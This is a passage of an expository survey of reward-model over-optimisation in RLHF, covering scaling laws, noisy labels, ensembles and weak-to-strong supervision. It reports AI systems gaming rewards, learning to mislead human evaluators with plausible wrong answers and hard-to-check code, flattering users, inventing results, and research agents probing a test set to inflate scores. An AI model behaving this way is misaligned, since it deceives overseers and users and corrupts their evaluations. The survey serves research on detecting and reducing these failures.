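An Atari game provides a true score, but measuring the true value of a chatbot's answers takes a great many human judgements. Gao and colleagues instead used a model as the rater. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from the InstructGPT project, supplied the gold reward, the standard treated as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by always picking the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. The smaller models' scores were the proxy reward,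 which the researchers then trained a policy to maximise or used to pick answers in best-of-N sampling. They could then easily check every answer against the gold reward.

The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two simple formulas fit the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

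Here $\alpha$ describes how quickly the gold reward improves at the start, and $\beta$ describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Each formula has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25 in the first formula, the gold reward peaks at 1.0 when the divergence is 4 nats, or roughly best-of-150. Halving $\beta$ moves the peak to 16 nats and doubles its height. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

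Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the policy could move further before the gold reward fell. Training the reward model on more comparisons also helped, although reward models of every size learned very little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy gained less from training because it started better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. Since independent normal errors can't make the gold reward fall, Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to kinds of answers that the reward model had not learned to judge.

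The gold model was not subject to fatigue and its scores were correct by definition, so the experiment can't capture any difference between a human rater's choices and values. The gold and proxy models also had the same architecture and might share weaknesses that would make the proxy look safer than it is.

Direct alignment algorithms fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model, but this doesn't avoid the decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these policies, as judged by GPT-4, also get better and then worse as they move away from the starting model. The second formula fitted these results too. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

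### How much improvement comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. There is a large collection of possible answers, and the value of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution. A prompt makes some of them suitable, and the policy has to choose among those. Whatever method turns the comparisons into a policy, the average improvement over the starting policy, $\Delta$, satisfies

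$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answers' values.
- $K$ is the divergence budget, the largest KL divergence from the starting policy that the developer allows, in nats.
- $M$ is the number of comparisons.
- $p$ is the chance that any given answer suits a prompt, so it measures how useful comparisons made for other prompts are for this one.

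With $p = 1$ and a thousand comparisons, the logarithm is 7.6, so the improvement can't exceed $3.9\sigma$ however far the policy moves. With a million comparisons, the logarithm is 14.5 and the limit is $5.4\sigma$, so a thousand times as much data raises the limit by only about 38%. The formula also suggests that, with a thousand comparisons, increasing the budget beyond 7.6 nats brings no guaranteed benefit and risks over-optimisation. This threshold rises by about 2.3 nats with each tenfold increase in data.

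The proof has two halves. The first uses only the divergence budget. The starting policy chooses without any information about the values, so its average result is the average value. A standard inequality from information theory then implies that, for every positive number $t$,

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

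The second half of the argument uses only the number of comparisons. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and on average at most $2pM$ of them suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gives an average result. The policy can't do better than picking the best of the suitable answers in the data, and the best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. This limit comes from how many answers the rater has seen, so it would still hold if the rater gave the exact value of each one instead of comparing pairs.

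Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get reasonably close to the limit. A million comparisons are enough to compare about 1,400 answers in every possible pair. Picking the best suitable answer gives an improvement of about $3.3\sigma$ when $p = 1$ and the budget is large enough, so the limit of $5.4\sigma$ is about 1.6 times what this method achieves. That ratio falls towards 1.4 as the data grow. Noisy labels give nearly the same result when there is enough data, because each answer appears in so many comparisons that the noise averages out.

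### Testing the formula on 300,000 comparisons

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the rater. A chatbot wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the large model compared them in 300 separate pairs per prompt, for 300,000 comparisons in total. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Each smaller model then picked the answer it scored highest from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The researchers varied the number of answers and recorded the highest average gold reward each model reached.

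For the smallest reward model, the predicted curve, based on $\sqrt{\log M}$, explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak. A curve based on $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3% and a straight line 57.1%, so the returns to extra comparisons clearly diminish fast. But a curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, which wasn't a statistically significant difference from the predicted curve. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ comes mainly from the larger reward models.

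In a second set of runs, the large model chose its labels at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. This changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels, but under this formula the changes fall mostly on pairs that are nearly equal, where a mistake matters little. The predicted curve still explained about 95% or 96% of the variation, although $\log M$ did slightly better for the smallest model. This good fit concerns the shape of the curve and doesn't show that noisy labels produced policies as good as clean ones.

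In the experiment, the researchers used no human raters and trained no policies. They selected answers from fixed pools, either by taking the best of N or by giving higher-scoring answers more weight, as an ideal policy trained with a KL penalty would. They also used the gold reward to find each peak, but a developer with real raters wouldn't have that reward.

The theory assumes that answers outside the comparisons can't be told apart, but a reward model is useful because it can score answers that no rater has seen. All the answers in the test were new, so the theory, taken literally, would predict no improvement on them. The experiment therefore supports the formula as a description of how returns diminish, but not the theory's explanation of why they do.

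### Small average errors and large losses

Developers usually check a reward model on answers like those in its training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the reward model may be less accurate on the answers the policy learns to give.

A reward model with a low average error on the first set can still lead to a large regret, meaning the difference in value between the best policy and the one the developer ends up with. The possible regret depends heavily on how far the policy can diverge from the starting model. If it can diverge by $K$ nats, it can confine itself to a kind of answer that the starting model gives with probability $e^{-K}$. At 10 nats, which OpenAI's researchers described as typical of what summarisation could withstand, that is one answer in about 22,000. If the reward model overrates those answers by 100 points and is perfect on all the rest, its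 average error is less than 0.005. No ordinary test would reveal the problem, yet a policy that gives only those answers would be overrated by 100 points.

At 2 nats, the same policy could only confine itself to a set of answers that makes up at least 13.5% of the starting model's output. Overestimating those answers by 100 points would add at least 13.5 to the average error, which a developer would surely notice. A low average error is therefore a useful guarantee if the policy stays close to the starting model, but the error has to shrink exponentially with distance to give the same guarantee further away. The formula of Aouad and colleagues has the same pattern, since a budget of $K$ nats requires on the order of $e^K$ comparisons.

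Collecting more data doesn't always produce a good policy. Zhu and colleagues (2023), cited by Aouad and colleagues, studied rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model in the usual way recovers these rewards as the data grow, but a policy trained on the fitted scores can still fail. Training on a pessimistic version of the scores, which lowers them for answers where data are sparse, succeeds if the comparisons cover the right kinds of answer.

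### Why a more accurate reward model can teach worse

A reward model that ranks every answer correctly may still train a policy poorly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to low reward variance, meaning that scores differ little among the answers a policy is likely to give. Reinforcement learning makes answers with above-average scores more likely. If a policy's usual answers score 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, the ranking may be perfect, but training moves the policy very little towards the best one.

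Multiplying all the scores by a thousand would fix that example, but it wouldn't be practical if the reward model also gave −1 to gibberish and +1 to brilliant answers. The model would then be using almost its whole scale on answers that the policy never writes, which therefore play no part in training.

Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the reward variance to the power of −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. In a simplified setting, they also show that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that misranks nearly every pair of answers, as long as the inaccurate model gives a very high score to one good answer that the policy sometimes produces.

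They tested this by training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, provided the gold reward. Some of the proxies learned from comparisons of the policy's own answers, some from comparisons of other models' answers, and some from a mixture. One further reward model was artificial, with the same ranking as the gold reward but scores squeezed closer together. The researchers put all the scores on a common scale before measuring variance:

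| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a proxy even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. After one pass, the increase in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. The negative correlation is largely due to the artificial model, which Razin and colleagues included to make this point, and the comparison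 covers only a few reward models. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94.

"Teaches worse" here means "teaches more slowly". When training continued longer, the policies trained on proxies stopped improving sooner, and some got worse. Policies trained on accurate reward models also reached a given gold reward with less divergence from the starting policy. Speed matters because developers usually stop after a few passes, but a reward model that teaches quickly and has poor accuracy can soon make a policy worse. In another experiment, training on the public reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in that model's own score, without a matching rise in gold reward.

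The result applies to reinforcement learning but not to best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. Because reward variance depends on the answers a policy usually gives, the best reward model for training one policy may not be the best for another, and in the paper's tests it wasn't. A leaderboard that ranks reward models by accuracy alone can't account for this.

### Limiting divergence and collecting fresh labels

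The most common remedy is to keep the policy close to its starting point. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. For a given divergence, it led to a higher proxy reward but no measurable improvement in gold reward, though they warn that this could depend on their settings. The penalty can keep a policy from moving too far, but without a gold reward, human judgements are needed to determine how far is too far. Another option is to cap the scores, which Kwa and colleagues note rules out the catastrophe caused by heavy tails.

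*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the reward model itself cautious, so the policy can be trained without a KL penalty. It proves that the resulting policy will be good if the comparisons cover some high-quality policy well. The proof assumes that the reward model could in principle represent the true reward, and the guarantee doesn't help if raters have never seen the kind of answer they would like best.

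Fresh labels deal with that problem more directly, and Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If a developer splits the training into $k$ equal rounds and fits a new reward model before each one, the final gold reward becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

Four rounds would add about $1.4\beta d$. This figure is calculated, not measured in an experiment, and assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round. The calculation also suggests that fresh labels won't reduce losses from random, independent error, which affect $\alpha$. Razin and colleagues found that reward models that were accurate on other models' answers but not on the policy's trained it poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation. This is another reason to collect labels on the policy's own answers.

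### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores the developer combines, for example by averaging them. In the earlier example with independent errors, the highest-scoring of 100 answers was worth 1.8. Averaging four reward models with separate errors of that size would raise this to 2.2. If half of the error variance were common to all four, the value would be only 2.0, and if all four made the same errors, it would stay at 1.8. Reward models trained on the same labels will presumably share any bias in those labels. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

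Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, compared ensembles with label smoothing, which trains a reward model to be less than certain about every label, and with their own method, BNRM. BNRM builds each score from a set of factors that can't be negative, and training pushes most of them towards zero. The hope is that this removes superficial features such as length. With 40,000 comparisons for training, the reward models made the right choice this often:

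| Method | Held-out comparisons, older base model | RewardBench, older base model | Held-out comparisons, newer base model | RewardBench, newer base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 68.8% | 64.5% | 74.5% | 75.7% |
| Label smoothing | 68.5% | 61.1% | 74.7% | 76.6% |
| Ensemble | 69.9% | 65.2% | 75.1% | 77.8% |
| BNRM | 74.2% | 72.5% | 77.2% | 79.7% |

The ensemble helped a little, and label smoothing hardly helped at all. BNRM did best, but its lead was smaller with the newer base model. Its scores also seemed to depend less on length. On a test in which the worse answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.12 for BNRM and 0.49 for the ordinary reward model.

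The evidence that BNRM produces better policies is weaker. Duan and colleagues used it to train two language models and tested them on eight benchmarks of skills such as mathematics and reading. They report large gains in the average score, but their averages for the starting models don't match the individual results. Averages recalculated from those results rise from 67.5 to 75.0 for one model and from 62.1 to 62.3 for the other. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the trained version of the first model in 51% of their judgements and the starting version in 31%. Neither expert compared the trained version with a policy trained on an ordinary reward model, so the preference could come from reinforcement learning in general.

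### Correcting for noisy labels

It is hard to say how much noise real preference data contains. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a program to flag suspicious labels in five public datasets. It flagged between 1% and 6% of labels in three datasets, but 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, both labelled by people. The program flags labels that a model wouldn't have predicted, so a high figure may partly reflect disagreement among raters or preferences that are difficult to learn.

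The SelectiveRM method compares each label with the reward model's predictions for similar answers and drops a set share of the labels, choosing those that fit worst. A later paper, *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), instead uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate how likely each of the others is to be wrong. CleanRM deals with labels that mark a single answer as good or bad, such as likes from users.

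The correction relies on a simple equation. Let $\mu$ be the chance that a good answer gets a bad label, and $\nu$ the chance that a bad answer gets a good one. Then

$$P(\text{labelled good}) = (1-\mu-\nu)\,P(\text{good}) + \nu$$

If good answers have a 20% chance ($\mu$) of being labelled bad, bad answers have a 10% chance ($\nu$) of being labelled good, and 66% of answers of some kind are labelled good, then (0.66 − 0.10)/0.70, or 80%, are actually good. CleanRM estimates both chances separately for each answer, because an answer that ignores a clear instruction is easier to label than one that trades sympathy against practical help. It then adjusts the training loss so that the effects of wrong labels cancel out on average. The proof that this works assumes that the estimated chances are correct.

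To test the method, Pan and colleagues took existing datasets, set aside 5% of the training labels as trusted, and deliberately corrupted the rest. They then used the resulting reward models to train two policies and measured how safely the policies behaved on three tests, where higher scores are better:

| Reward model | Qwen3-8B: HarmBench | Qwen3-8B: FFT | Qwen3-8B: DAN | LLaMA3.1-8B: HarmBench | LLaMA3.1-8B: FFT | LLaMA3.1-8B: DAN |
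|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.665 | 0.287 | 0.595 | 0.522 | 0.399 | 0.463 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.727 | 0.432 | 0.661 | 0.648 | 0.544 | 0.531 |
| CleanRM | 0.794 | 0.515 | 0.750 | 0.696 | 0.582 | 0.575 |

Label noise carries over into a policy's behaviour, and correcting for it when fitting the reward model makes a substantial difference. On most of the tests, SelectiveRM achieved about half of CleanRM's gain or more without any trusted labels.

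But the correction can only be as good as the trusted labels. Here, the trusted labels were the datasets' original ones, and the researchers knew which others they had corrupted. For a rater who can't explain their values, a trusted label might be one the rater confirmed after a second look, but such labels would still reflect a habit like favouring long answers.

### A weak rater teaching a stronger model

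A noisy rater may also have less knowledge than the model trained on its labels. Researchers study this case, called weak-to-strong supervision, by having a small model label data for a larger one. They test whether the larger model copies the small model's mistakes or learns the intended task. This resembles the old finding that equations fitted to clinicians' judgments could outperform the clinicians, except that the larger model also has knowledge that did not come from the labels.

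In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. The teacher was a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with true labels} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

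If the teacher were right 60% of the time and a student trained on true labels were right 80% of the time, a student that reached 70% would have a PGR of 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, including the simplest, from Burns and colleagues (2023), who introduced this kind of experiment. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as agents, then spent five days on the problem and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

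Several of the agents' methods use information already in the student to decide which of the teacher's labels to trust. One, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely the teacher is to have mislabeled each pair, much as CleanRM does, and combines that estimate with the student's initial prediction. Another (0.75) keeps the half of the labels that best fit the patterns the student already detects in the data. A third (0.93) searches the student's internal representations for a consistent distinction between better and worse answers, and gives most weight to labels that agree with it.

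These methods remove a teacher's random errors well, but a filter that keeps predictable labels would probably also keep those that reflect a consistent bias toward long answers. The methods also need a student that can already predict fairly well what people like. That is plausible for chatbot answers in general, but less so for one person's unusual taste, where the student's initial predictions may be what needs correcting.

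The score of 0.97 is probably too high as well, because the agents could submit predictions and see their test score as often as they liked. Some changed a single prediction and checked whether the score went up, which revealed the right answer for that pair. Some also trained many versions of a model and kept whichever happened to score best. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says that the researchers detected and disqualified entries that involved cheating, but Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set in effect became part of the development process.

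Tests on other tasks better show how well the methods generalize. The best one reached 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code. Another reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. The researchers also tested the method that estimates the teacher's errors, using Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, and Anthropic's own preference data. Accuracy rose by half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. They suspect the gain was small because they used a simple way of asking the model for its initial opinion.

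The study tested the students only on predicting preferences and didn't train any policy on their scores.

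## What happened when models were trained on learned preferences

The simulations used another model for the final evaluation of each policy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used human judges instead. They trained language models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or parts of words), then had people compare the results with summaries written by the posts' authors.

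The raters had to picture a reader who sees only the summary. Their instructions listed six qualities, including accuracy, clarity and concision, roughly in order of importance. The researchers gave no firm rule for trading one quality off against another and had to teach that part of their standard by example. The instructions described it as "something you'll pick up through practice and feedback on our website".

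OpenAI's researchers trained their raters carefully because raters in the earlier experiment by Ziegler and colleagues had rewarded copied sentences. According to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, they hired about 80 contractors, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking how often the contractors agreed with them. On one set of comparisons, contractors agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. When the researchers discussed a comparison, their agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion raised agreement much less among the safety researchers in *TASTE*, perhaps because a summary can be checked against its post and a research proposal has nothing comparable.

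The finished dataset held nearly 65,000 comparisons. Raters preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the human-written summaries, and about 70% for a policy with 6.7 billion parameters. Some of the larger policy's lead came from length, because raters tended to like longer summaries and the policy learned to use most of the space it had. Correcting for length lowered its figure to 65%.

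The policies also summarised news articles well, although their reinforcement learning had used only Reddit posts. The larger policy did almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, and its summaries were much shorter. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) later rebuilt the whole procedure with open models and again found that quality improved with model size.

The people who judged the summaries came from the same pool as those who had trained the reward model, so the experiment mainly shows that the policy pleased the people it had learned from. That is a fair test of whether the reward model could do their job. The researchers also agreed with these judgments 73% of the time, as often as the raters agreed with one another. The comparison with imitation is weaker, because the imitating models learned from whatever Reddit users had happened to write. Stiennon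 and colleagues couldn't afford to pay people to spend the same thousands of hours writing excellent summaries to imitate, so some of the gain may come from careful human work in general rather than from comparisons in particular.

### Past the peak

Stiennon and colleagues then tested how much optimization an earlier version of the reward model could withstand. They trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked raters to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. A little training improved the summaries. With more, raters liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. Gao and colleagues later found curves of the same general shape using a model in place of human raters.

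OpenAI gives an example from a post by an athletic 28-year-old who asks whether it is too late to take up gymnastics. The over-optimised summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ends in swearing. The successful 6.7-billion-parameter policy had moved 14 nats from its starting model, while at least one policy in the stress test had moved 250 nats.

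The reward model showed a milder version of this fault even before any model was trained hard against it. The researchers asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether others preferred the edited versions. People preferred them 84.1% of the time, and the larger reward model scored them higher 82.8% of the time. But the raters favored longer summaries, and the reward model favored them more strongly. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

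Even so, the learned score was a better target than ROUGE, the formula researchers had been using, which counts the overlap in wording between a summary and a human-written one. ROUGE matched raters' preferences about 57% of the time on summaries from the imitating models, and about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, on summaries from a policy trained with human feedback. The reward models still matched raters' preferences 62% of the time on that policy's summaries. When the researchers used each measure to pick the best of N summaries, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward models.

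### Copying a rater badly and copying a rater's mistakes

Anyone can see that the gymnastics summary is bad. The reward model failed to reproduce the raters' judgments, and new labels on the policy's outputs can often correct this.

New labels don't help when raters approve of something they would reject if they looked more closely. Raters made this mistake with the robot hand. The reward model may then accurately reproduce the raters' mistake. Finding it takes a judge who knows more than the raters did, perhaps because they have more time or an answer key. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", since the model approximates choices that only partly capture what people prefer.

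The two faults can occur together. Raters who prefer long summaries may be mistaken, and a reward model can add a second error by exaggerating that preference. A policy trained on that reward model will write long summaries for both reasons.

### More convincing wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) set out to distinguish answers that look right from correct ones. They chose two tasks with answer keys so they could check both the evaluators and the policies.

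In the first task, a language model read a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers and argued for it. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

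The researchers tried three rewards. For the questions, they trained one reward model on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and another on people's ratings of arguments about this kind of passage. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators usually tried two or three simple test cases, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This rule had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another, and higher than the 0.49 between the verdicts and true correctness.

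Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the evaluators' verdicts a great deal:

| | Questions, general preferences | Questions, task ratings | Programs, two easy tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in share of outputs approved | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

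The last row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the comparison is on the same problems. In the middle column, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The evaluators spent at least as long checking answers after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on questions both times, and their time on programs rose slightly, from 540 seconds to 558. Before training, a model arguing for a wrong answer often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence. Afterwards its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence, including statistics, was plausible. Its programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on running tests. In one case the trained model's program passed every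 test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with the answer key as the reward. These models became more accurate, and evaluators' approval of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

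### A dispute about the cause

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found from the code that the question-answering experiments had left out most of the passage. The policy received only the first few hundred tokens, and the reward models received none of the passage. GPT-4o, which they used as a check, judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. When they reran the original setup, the trained policy gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers.

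If a policy can't find the right answer and its reward model can't recognise it, training can only improve how the policy presents its answers. Chandna and colleagues therefore gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. Accuracy hardly improved when the newer model was used with the old shortened passages, so most of the gain evidently came from the full text.

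Wen and colleagues replied in the LessWrong version of the critique that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They stood by the claim that the deception was unintended. But their evaluators did have the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it represented. The question-answering result is therefore a poor example of a reward model copying its raters' mistakes, though it is decent evidence that policies learn to persuade when the reward can't depend on the truth.

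The programming result is more credible. Its reward imitated how people check programs, and the policy learned to pass those checks, including ones it had never seen, without writing better programs. But about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short here too, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this experiment, but they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. They repeated only one of the three settings and none of the human evaluations. They don't doubt the general claim that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but the strength of that incentive in a well-run system remains uncertain.

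### Idea generators trained on citations

Research ideas have no answer key, and raters can hardly tell in ten minutes which will turn out well. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used the scientific community's citations instead of raters. They assumed that, of two papers from the same subfield and about the same time, the one with more citations contained the better idea.

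The dataset contained 720,341 pairs of papers, drawn from 2.1 million published up to 2024, and 83% of the pairs were in physics. In each pair, one paper led the other by at least eight citations and by at least 30%. A language model, called the judge, was given both papers' titles, abstracts and dates. It reasoned in writing, then predicted which paper had more citations. Training rewarded correct predictions.

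The test pairs had wider gaps, of at least 32 citations and 50%, which should make them easier. To offset any preference for whichever paper came first, the researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted a prediction only if it was right both times. Consistent guessing would score 50%. They trained judges of several sizes, and these are the results for two of them:

| Test | Small judge, before and after training | Large judge, before and after training |
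|---|---|---|
| 1,000 held-out pairs | 58.1%, 77.3% | 69.7%, 82.7% |
| 904 pairs of papers from 2025 | 64.7%, 80.9% | 71.7%, 83.1% |
| 611 pairs with different review scores at a conference | 65.3%, 79.4% | 76.8%, 88.5% |
| 599 pairs with different amounts of online attention | 70.5%, 82.6% | 78.1%, 86.3% |
| 160 pairs of biology papers | 53.1%, 56.3% | 65.0%, 70.6% |

The large judge's 82.7% was slightly above the 81.6% of GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model with no such training, but a difference of 11 pairs in a thousand could be luck. There is stronger evidence that the training helped, because the judges improved on papers they couldn't have seen and on measures other than citations. They also improved on pairs of papers by the same computer scientist, so they weren't just recognising famous names or institutions. The conference test is easier than it sounds, because it drew its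 papers from the best- and worst-reviewed tenths of each year. The small gains in biology, a field missing from the training pairs, suggest that some of what the judges learned doesn't transfer well to other fields.

Tong and colleagues then used the small judge as a reward model to train two policies. Each policy read the title and abstract of a recent, highly cited paper and wrote eight proposals for follow-up work. As in the fiction experiments, the judge compared every pair of proposals, and each proposal's reward was its share of wins. After the policies had trained on 4,000 papers, the researchers compared their ideas for 200 other papers with those of the same models before this training. The smaller policy's ideas won 76.5% of the time and the larger policy's 81.5%. For 200 papers published later in the year, the figures were 76.0% and 83.0%.

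Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, decided all these contests by voting on each pair of ideas. They were asked which paper has more citations, in the same words the judge had been given during training. Together they were right about 84.4% of the real papers in the held-out test, which is a reason to take their votes seriously. But they are not very independent evaluators, because the policy had been trained to produce ideas that a language model would favor when judging citations from an abstract.

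A second comparison shows that most of the improvement did not require citation data. The researchers also trained the larger policy using the small judge before it had any citation training, when it was still a general-purpose model. That policy won 73.0% of its contests, which accounts for 23 of the 31.5 points by which the best version beat an even split. The remaining 8.5 points are about twice the standard error with 200 papers. On the later papers, the policy trained with the general-purpose judge won 70.5%, leaving a more convincing gap of 12.5 points. Training the judge on citations therefore seems to have helped, though it added less than the general-purpose judge had already achieved.

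Nobody carried out any of the ideas, which is a serious gap because the policy had to present each one as the title and abstract of a finished paper. In one example, the trained policy proposed rewarding a model for exploring solutions it was unsure about, and its abstract cited invented tests in mathematics, coding and science as confirming the benefits. The untrained version's abstract also contained invented results, so the evaluators were comparing imaginary findings. Gemini 3 Pro favoured the trained policy's proposal partly because it was "better-branded", and GPT-5.2 favoured it because other researchers could adopt it easily. Those are quite good reasons to expect citations, but weaker reasons to think the idea would work.

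Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation may not reflect the ideas' real impact, and suggest implementing some of them. Even that would not show whether the reward model matches a rater's private standards. Citations reflect what a field used, and a scientist who thinks the field is working on the wrong problems would want a different reward model.

### Flattery in preference data

The most familiar complaint about models trained on human preferences is sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in raters' comparisons of answers. They used the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public preference data, had a language model describe each pair of answers by 23 features, and fitted a regression to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Raters tended to prefer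 answers that matched the user's beliefs.

The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, managed about 72%. Much of what these raters responded to evidently did have names, even if the raters wouldn't have listed them. (The two models may have been right about different pairs, and a language model still had to recognise each feature in the text.)

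*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined whether people preferred validating answers in three datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs showed no difference and the size of the effect varied between datasets. The largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate, and so wasn't flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) scored both the preference data and the example answers that models learn to imitate, since a model could pick up sycophancy from those examples before it is trained with a reward model.

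A weak tendency in the data can still become a strong one in the policy. Suppose two answers are equally good except that one flatters the user, and raters pick the flattering one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its score is 0.2 higher. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, the policy with the highest penalised reward gives them in the ratio

$$\frac{\pi(\text{flattering})}{\pi(\text{plain})} = e^{0.2/\beta}$$

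With $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty strength in the main runs of Stiennon and colleagues, the ratio is about 55 to 1, so the policy flatters the user 98% of the time. Training may stop well short of this optimum. But the calculation shows how a dataset in which raters barely favour flattery could produce a model that flatters nearly everyone, so a small average effect in the data is little reassurance.

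### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

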